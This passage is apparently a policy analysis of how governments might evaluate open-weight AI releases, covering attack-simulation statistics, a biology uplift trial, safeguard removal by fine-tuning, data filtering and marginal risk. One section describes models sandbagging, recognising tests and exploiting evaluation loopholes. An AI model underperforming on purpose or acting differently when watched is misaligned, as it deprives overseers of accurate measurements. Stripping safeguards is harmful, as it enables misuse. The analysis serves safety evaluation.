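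UK AISI planned to test K3 again on the same basis as the other open-weight models after its weights were released. Private companies have examined it too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was far more reliable at long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had not solved any challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder set, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

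### What a failure proves

A single success at a simulated attack shows that a model can complete it, even if every other attempt fails, as long as the evaluators confirm that the model didn't cheat, for example by looking up the solution online. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, token limit and number of attempts it was given.

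The number of attempts is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians usually set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

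An evaluator who sees a model fail 10 out of 10 attempts can say with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds less than 26 percent of the time, but cannot rule out a success rate of 10 percent. Getting the limit below 1 percent takes 299 failures in a row.

An attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). But a government test of 10 attempts on the same model would record no successes about 60 percent of the time.

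UK AISI estimated that a full run on its network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 50 runs would cost $2,300 and 299 would cost less than $14,000, so the government could afford many more than 10. Even the larger sum is trivial compared with the harm from wrongly blocking or allowing the release of a frontier model.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If a model lacks the skill to get past a particular firewall, it may fail there 50 times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their adapted gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking exercises at least once. They thought a well-funded group might make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws on its own machines, where nobody is watching. Doing so on a live network would be much riskier, because even the first failed attempt could alert the defenders and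 get the intruder caught.

Running a test more times does not fix its other limits. An evaluator who runs a model 299 times with poor tools gets a precise estimate of how well it performs with those tools, but not of how well it could perform with better ones. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in a model but "cannot show that it is safe," as Zhang recounts. He did not expect more investment to solve this soon.

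Krueger is right if "show" means prove. But failing by a wide margin can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model can't solve beginners' exercises after evaluators have adapted it, given it good tools and let it run for days, it is very unlikely to break into a bank next year. Models that come close to passing are harder to judge, and they are the ones governments most need to decide about.

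### A laboratory trial with people

None of these tests measures uplift. The most direct way to measure it is to give a model to one group of people but not to another, and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

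For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that customers encounter.

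The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on some parts. For example, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish it.

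At the time, leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The trial suggests some reasons why this didn't lead to success in the lab. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it than by reading about it.

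Too few people finished to conclude that AI gave no help. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for those models and those people, but a modest one is quite possible.

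If about 6 percent of people can finish unaided and a model doubles that share, researchers need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times the size of this trial. Researchers could use easier tasks to get more successes, but then they would learn less about the difficult ones.

A trial like this is also too slow for a decision about a single release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the results came out six months later, when the companies already had newer models. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA at most 60 days. For most models, officials will have to rely on question sets and simulations, and use occasional trials to learn how well those scores predict what people can do in practice. The trial completed in 2025 suggests that a high score on written biology questions should not be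 enough to block a release. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who might need only the kind of advice that models are good at giving.

### From a score to a verdict

Whether a model passes an evaluation depends on the threshold as well as the results. Two rules that both sound reasonable could have led to opposite decisions about Kimi K3, which completed the 32-step network once. K3 would have failed if a government had decided in advance to bar the release of any model able to complete the network, but it would have passed easily if the rule had barred only models that completed it in more than half of their attempts.

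One success in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent, so a threshold needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a number. Small tests will favor release if officials may block a model only when they are confident that it exceeds the threshold. If the developer must instead show that its model is below the threshold, small tests will favor refusal, and the developer will have a good reason to pay for more runs.

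Some thresholds require so much judgment that no test score can settle whether a model crosses them. OpenAI's advisory group had to decide whether a model that answers written questions well but struggles with protocols would give a novice "meaningful" help. Anthropic had a related difficulty in February 2026. According to Zhang, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling such things out might soon become impossible with current methods.

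Anthropic could release that model anyway and monitor how people used it. If an open-weight model solves 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the threshold is 50 percent, evaluators have to ask whether a better harness could make up the difference within a year. A capability score doesn't measure whether the model's safeguards would survive release or whether attackers could do as well with a model they already have, so evaluators have to assess those separately.

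### When a model behaves differently in a test

This section has so far assumed that a model does as well as it can when tested, but that assumption is becoming less safe. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Researchers have also seen models do worse in evaluations than in other settings, which is called sandbagging.

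A model could underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities without plotting anything. During training, developers reward a model for some answers and penalize it for others. If the dangerous requests it met were often tidy, artificial exercises, and it was rewarded for declining them or doing them badly, it may do the same whenever a request looks like an exercise. A simulated company with implausible employee names and exactly one way to break in looks like an exercise, so the same model might perform better on a real network.

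Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, weakens a pass, meaning a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability, far more than it weakens a failing result. A model can do worse work than it is capable of, but it can't produce a working exploit without the ability to write one. Loopholes can make a model look more capable than it is, because it can score well by finding the answer key or guessing from the way the choices are worded. Evaluators can usually catch this by reading the record of what the model did and checking that the attack works. It is much harder to tell from a record of failure whether the model could have done better.

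Evaluators can make their tests look more like real work. With the weights, they can also search the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognizes a test, though researchers can't yet interpret those calculations reliably. Further training may also help, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the task. If a few days of training raise a model's score from 5 to 60 percent, the evaluators may not know whether it learned the skill or already had it. The difference hardly matters for a decision about publishing the weights, since anyone who downloads them could do the same training.

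## Whether safeguards can survive once weights are public

Whether a government can test an open-weight model with its safeguards in place depends on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard holds when someone with the weights tries to remove it. Suppose a model could explain how to make a dangerous virus but refuses to. If it would still refuse after strangers had downloaded and altered it, officials could take the refusal into account and let the model pass. If anyone can remove the refusal in an afternoon, officials have to judge the release by everything the model can do.

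### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Near the end of training, developers usually reward a model for refusing certain questions. By then it has learned from virology papers and hacking manuals. Refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a little more training can bring the answers back, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked.

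People can also weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes may make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this change.

Some researchers have tried to make a finished model forget a subject, a process called unlearning. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods have tended to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and other researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning the model on a handful of unrelated examples.

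The customer checks, filters and monitoring that protect a closed model work only on servers the developer controls, so they don't protect a model once its weights are public. A developer can publish a screening program with the weights. A school or a bank will probably leave it on, which prevents some accidents, but an attacker can run the model without it.

### Leaving the material out of training

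In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full dataset for some and, for others, a version without biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The researchers drew a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on such biology. Their strictest filter dropped any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the collection. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

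The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the biology that had been filtered out, they scored close to chance when they could not compare the possible answers. These biology questions covered fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so the scores measure knowledge of the subject, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

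The researchers then attacked their own models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than 10 times as long as the best alternative the researchers tested. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those alternatives but had no effect on the filtered models, so filtering also protects against accidents like the hospital's.

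But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine or gives it a folder of papers can therefore restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject, prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the papers.

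O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right papers may not gain much from the model. That is probably true if the model only repeats what the papers contain. A more capable model might compare 30 papers and explain why an experiment keeps failing, which a search engine can't do.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. They think good data may be the larger obstacle, because the biology documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might find it harder to assemble truly dangerous material, although nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

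### What researchers found in 2026

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had the data. They then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers already filter the training data for some of these models, including Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

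Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on most tests with other proteins about the same, and the effect grew with model size. But retraining the largest model on the missing sequences restored its ability to predict them, at a cost of between $47 and $79. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not have to spend $200,000 on data. The researchers measured predictions and do not claim that the retrained model could design a dangerous virus.

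Because the cost of recovery rose with model size, they think it might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The size of that obstacle is hard to estimate. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055 percent of the number used in the original training. If the same share were enough for a model that cost $14 million to train, the attack would cost less than $8,000. But nobody has published such an experiment on a frontier model, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

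Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a stronger method, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical sentence from an article about farming and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

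The factor of 7,000 compares models before anyone attacks them, so it doesn't measure how much harder the filter is to undo. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the filtered one needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as one that had gone through unlearning. They warn that filtering might stop improving with scale, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

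In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained models to be bad at medicine. They filtered out medical documents, then brought some of them back every 50 training steps and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding documents with false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit.

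The new method worked much better. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model on that kind of text, compared with 0.10 million for a model that used filtering alone. The new method hardly reduced general ability, though the model became somewhat worse at biology.

The increase was more than 20-fold, but from a tiny starting point. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 2.09 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, or half a minute on one modern chip. This is partly because the unfiltered model was small and had little medical knowledge, so matching it took little training. Glarou and Jaggi found that the advantage over filtering grew with model size, so the method is worth testing on larger models, but it does not yet give officials a reason to pass a frontier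 model they would otherwise fail.

Even a filter that worked perfectly would have drawbacks. A model trained without information about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same technique can suppress any information someone considers unwanted. A government could use it to produce models trained on data that never mentions a massacre, and more durable filtering would serve that purpose better.

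### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small part of that data. Filtering seems to work poorly on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Much of the knowledge needed to make a pathogen is precise, such as how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory.

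A model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, it has to understand what the program does and notice where the programmer made a mistake, and it can learn to do both from everyday code and bug reports. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still end up with a model that can work out an attack. Deleting the everyday code as well would make the model much worse at writing software, which is one of the main things customers want from it.

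OpenAI's study of gpt-oss fits this explanation, because extra training on hacking barely helped, and the model does not seem to have been held back by a lack of specialist knowledge. A model that can run programs can also make up for some missing knowledge by trying an attack, reading the error message and trying again.

Choosing what to delete is difficult too. Rathi and Radford note that the word "virus" can refer to biology or computer security, depending on context. Their filter also selects text by subject, and text about a subject does not always teach the skill. A lesson on how computers manage memory might help a future hacker more than a news story about a cyberattack, but a filter for hacking would be more likely to remove the news story.

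In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment, a study of the kind of modular training that Amodei mentioned in July. They trained models to store knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and some specialized code in separate modules. A developer could then remove a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users.

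In models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. So developers can make a small model worse at cybersecurity without doing much damage to its other abilities. But models of that size are far too weak to break into a company's systems on their own, so the experiment can't show whether a frontier model without its cybersecurity module would still work out how to break in from its knowledge of programming.

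For now, published research gives some support to a developer's claim to have filtered dangerous biology out of a model. It gives much less support to the same claim about hacking, which is the only danger that the test under Order 14409 covers.

### What developers say they do

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, say that filtering training data is one of the most durable defenses for open weights, though an incomplete one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have reported filtering some training data, according to Rathi and Radford.

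Outsiders can't tell how much protection this filtering gives. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filter worked. Meta reported extra safety training for Muse Spark Open. If that training taught the model to refuse more requests, people who download the weights can undo it.

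A government tester with early access could check such claims by retraining the model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it regains the knowledge. The tester should also give the model relevant papers to read, since that was the weakness O'Brien and colleagues found. A developer whose model still performed badly in both tests would have a good argument for release.

### Closed models have weak safeguards too

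MacCarthy rejects the idea that safeguards on open-weight models are pointless because people can remove them. He argues that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, by distilling the models or by using the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Tse and colleagues agree that fine-tuning through such services can override a closed model's safeguards. Rathi and Radford add that attackers have found cheap ways past the programs that screen a closed model's prompts and answers.

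MacCarthy is right that developers should include safeguards anyway. Most people never try to remove them, and a model that refuses by default may stop someone acting on impulse. His argument also implies that regulators should not assume a closed model is safe because it refused during a test. They should have evaluators attack its safeguards as well.

But a closed model's developer can respond when its safeguards fail. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples, test the altered model and shut it down. Distilling a closed model requires collecting many of its answers, which the developer may notice. The developer won't catch everyone, but each attacker risks losing access.

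It therefore makes sense to give an open-weight model credit only for safeguards that survive the evaluators' attempts to remove them. Refusal training would get almost no credit. Filtering dangerous biology data out of the training set might get some, depending on the attacker. An amateur with $100 might not manage to assemble the missing data, but a state weapons program could, and any group that restored the model's ability could publish the modified model for the amateur to download.

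## How much a release adds for attackers and for defenders

Publishing a model's weights can add little danger even if the model looks dangerous in every test, because the people who would misuse it may already have something just as good. A model well behind the frontier may still add a lot of danger if it is the first one that criminals can run in private. So before officials base a release decision on a test result, they need to know what attackers and defenders could do without the model.

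### The marginal-risk test

NTIA relied on marginal risk when it declined to recommend restrictions in July 2024. Five months earlier, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had recommended judging how much open models add to the risk of misuse compared with closed models and existing technology such as web search. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but a few worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

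They proposed assessing marginal risk in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two years later, the steps might look like this:

1. Specify the threat. A criminal gang buys a stolen password for a small company's network and wants to encrypt the company's files for ransom.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. Gangs already do this with skilled hackers, and some use AI tools.
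3. Describe the existing defenses. The company may have backups, up-to-date software and someone who watches for intruders.
4. Give evidence of what the release adds. K3 completed UK AISI's simulated company network once in 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before it, stalled about a third of the way through.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Tested backups and a second login check would stop many such attacks, though plenty of small companies have neither.
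6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so K3 might do worse on a real one.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams. Most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Researchers had also examined different steps in assessing risk, which helps explain why they disagreed so sharply. One might show that a model writes convincing scam emails, and another might reply that spam filters already catch most scams, without either estimating how many more victims there would be.

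In 2024 the team thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because people had used earlier tools for the same purpose without disaster. That judgment has held up poorly, since by April 2026 Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding such flaws. The team had expected its conclusions to change as models and defenses changed, and the six steps are still useful.

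Evidence for the fourth step is hard to find when people run a model privately. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, drawing on security analyses by AI companies. Companies can produce such analyses because they see how customers use their closed models. Nobody has a similar record for the copies of GLM-5.2 on private servers, so a lack of documented attacks with open-weight models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

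### Choosing the baseline

The result can depend on the baseline, which is whatever officials compare the new model with. Suppose amateur criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into small companies. With search engines and ordinary hacking tools, 20 attempts succeed. With closed models whose safeguards they have partly evaded, 80 succeed. With the best open-weight model already available, 90 succeed, and with the new model, 100 succeed.

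Success is five times as likely with the new model as with search engines, 25 percent more likely than with closed models, and only 11 percent more likely than with the existing open-weight model. All three figures are correct, so an official who wants to block the release can cite the first and the developer can cite the last.

The right baseline for a decision about one release is what attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private. In 2026 that is rarely a search engine alone. The laboratory trial with novices compared AI with the internet because the researchers wanted to know whether AI helped at all. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, so it was right to compare the model with DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could already download.

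Closed models can be a misleading baseline for what a release adds for attackers. UK AISI tests them with key safeguards switched off, but a criminal has to get past filters and account checks and may lose access halfway through an attack. The American and British testers found that K3 performed "significantly below" the best closed models, according to NIST. That finding is little help in judging what K3 adds for a criminal who can't get an unrestricted version of those models.

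A release can add risk even if the model can't do anything new, because it can make attacks cheaper. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

But the largest open-weight models are expensive to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. People who want to use only an ordinary computer have to wait longer. In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year or less, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

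### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long attackers wait before they can download abilities that once existed only behind a company's controls. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Others have measured hacking separately or estimated the lag for a single model:

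| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
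| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't clearly show whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on its tests. But Epoch's average lag for general ability rose from three months to four. Epoch's October estimate for hacking came after April, when the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen. UK AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

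The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may train on public questions or similar ones. The post also cautions that people running private benchmarks often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, some of which may run them badly. CAISI's estimate of eight months, the longest in the table, came from tests that included two held-out benchmarks.

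The lag can differ between parts of the same attack. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, where models have to write working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If those scores are right, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws, the skill defenders need most, but still trailed at writing working attacks, which only attackers have to do.

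All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched. An official considering a delay needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, and that could be longer. In May the average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

None of the measurements covers help with biological weapons, and UK AISI says readers can't apply its results to other abilities. An official who assumes a lag of four to seven months in biology therefore has no measurement to support that figure.

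### Small increases that add up

If officials always compare a new model with the best one already public, they can allow a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule permits any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk, and five developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 10 percent. Every release complies with the rule, but together they raise the risk by 61 percent (1.10<sup>5</sup> = 1.61). After 10 such releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

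The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a problem Transformer raised when it criticized OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss.

Officials could instead fix the baseline, for example at the risk in January 2026, and allow a total increase of 10 percent. This would limit the total risk but reward whoever publishes first. The first developer would use up the whole allowance, so the second would have to keep its model private, even though it adds no more risk than the first one did. A third developer whose model only equals the first should still be free to publish it, since blocking it would protect nobody.

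The 61 percent figure also holds only if defenses stay the same. If better security reduced the risk by 9 percent between releases, it would cancel nearly all of each 10 percent increase (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1.00). This suggests that officials could update the baseline better by raising the allowance when they have evidence that companies are installing patches faster or that hospitals have working backups, and leaving it alone when the only change is that another dangerous model is available.

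In practice nobody can measure risk to within 10 percent. A test of 10 attempts, like K3's on the simulated network, could easily miss an increase of that size. Officials who compare each model only with the last release will therefore tend to miss gradual increases in risk. They can partly avoid this by also comparing it with older models, where the difference should be large enough to see.

### What a delay buys

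If the government blocks a release and another developer, perhaps abroad, publishes an equally capable model six months later, the restriction has delayed attackers by at most six months. For a model at the frontier, the longest possible delay is roughly the time open-weight models need to catch up. For a model that already trails the frontier, the delay may be much shorter, because several competitors could be close to publishing something similar. Other developers matched gpt-oss, for example, within weeks.

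The value of the delay depends on how much damage it avoids and how much benefit users lose. In another illustration, publishing the model would cause $50 million a month in additional damage from attacks, and its users would gain $30 million a month in benefits that they could not get from existing models. A six-month delay avoids $300 million in damage and costs users $180 million, so the public is $120 million better off. If the benefits are worth $60 million a month instead, the same delay leaves the public $60 million worse off.

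With steady monthly figures like these, a longer lag widens the gap between the two sides but doesn't change which is larger. The length of the lag can still determine whether a restriction is worthwhile if the restriction has its own costs. If testing, lawyers and lost investment come to $50 million, a six-month delay in the first case is still worth $70 million. A one-month delay would save only $20 million before those costs, for a net loss of $30 million.

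This calculation treats the damage as avoided, but a delay may only postpone it. A hospital that does nothing during a six-month delay will be just as vulnerable at the end of it, while one that uses the time to replace old software will prevent some of the attacks. UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for this reason. The lag matters most when defenders already have access to the best closed models.

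Mozilla is a good example of what defenders can do with early access to a model. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its usual monthly rate. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credited both better models and their own improved methods of directing them. Mozilla would not have had this head start if Anthropic had published the model's weights on the first day.

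A fix can also help attackers, because the changed code shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had developed working attacks from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. During a delay, defenders therefore need to find and repair flaws, and also get the repairs to users faster than someone with an open-weight model can turn them into attacks.

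In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn writes that Project Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good before open-weight models caught up. In these programs, leading American companies used their models to help others repair software. But jyn argues that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 now lets almost anyone run attacks continuously with little human involvement. That claim goes further than the published tests of open-weight models, most of which used targets that nobody was defending.

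*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by only two weeks for safety evaluations, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Two weeks is enough to find serious problems in a model and perhaps to warn a few software companies, but it is far too short for a county hospital to replace its network equipment. Z.ai's decision shows that a developer of open weights can survive a short delay, but we can infer little from it about the effects of a six-month delay.

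### What defenders gain

The case for open weights in cyber defense rests partly on an intrusion at Hugging Face in July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intruder that uploaded a malicious dataset and used it to run code on a company server. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through alerts.

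Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. With the model's help, the company took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It also didn't have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

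Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) credited the Chinese model with both detecting the attack and analyzing it afterward, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. When Hugging Face wrote its account, it did not know which model had attacked it; OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

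Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." This conclusion is narrower than the one some supporters of open weights have drawn, and the evidence supports it. One company with unusual AI expertise needed an open-weight model in an emergency and used it well.

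The marginal test should apply to benefits as well. Hugging Face clearly gained from a capable open-weight model, but its account doesn't cover how an older one would have done. Perhaps DeepSeek V4 Pro could have sorted the same logs in a day. If so, blocking GLM-5.2 would have delayed the company by some hours, and blocking every capable open-weight model would have hurt it much more. Reading a log is also easier than breaking into a network. A rule that blocked only models able to complete UK AISI's simulated attack would have allowed GLM-5.2, but a rule that blocked any model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 might not have.

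Closed providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. A company like Hugging Face could easily register, but a small hospital may not have done so before it discovers an intruder, and it may not want to send patient records to an outside company. Open weights are most valuable to defenders like this hospital, if they have the hardware and someone who knows how to run the model.

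Attackers also showed interest in GLM-5.2. In June, nine days after the model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to get past its safeguards. In the same article, the company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. Forum talk is weaker evidence than Hugging Face's detailed account of a real investigation. But defenders publish what they did more often than criminals do, so the public record will tend to make the balance look more favorable to defenders than it is.

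The coalition behind the July letter argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. In April, Mozilla had a greater advantage because it could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview and most attackers could not. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, attackers could have started using it on the same day as Mozilla. Smaller software projects without early access would have gained from publication, though many might have struggled to fix hundreds of flaws before someone exploited one.

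### Whether one rule can suit cyber operations and biology

Software companies can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of people. Amodei worries that biology has no equivalent. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that sufficiently capable models might help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defense would be a "multi-year operational task in the best case." His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. US regulators authorized the first of those vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose.

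If preparation takes three years, a six-month delay provides only a sixth of the time needed, but it could still be worthwhile because the potential harm is so large. If releasing a model added a one-in-10,000 chance each month that someone would start a pandemic that killed a million people, a six-month delay would avoid about 600 expected deaths, even if nobody prepared. The real probability is unknown, and the 2025 trial with novices is not enough to determine it.

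Withholding a model also hurts defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Everyone who runs a network has to defend it, and most will never be on a list of trusted partners. Far fewer people need a model's help with dangerous viruses, and many of them work in laboratories that a government or a university already supervises. A developer could check their credentials and give them controlled access. Some would still lose out, especially vaccine researchers in countries that American companies and officials don't trust.

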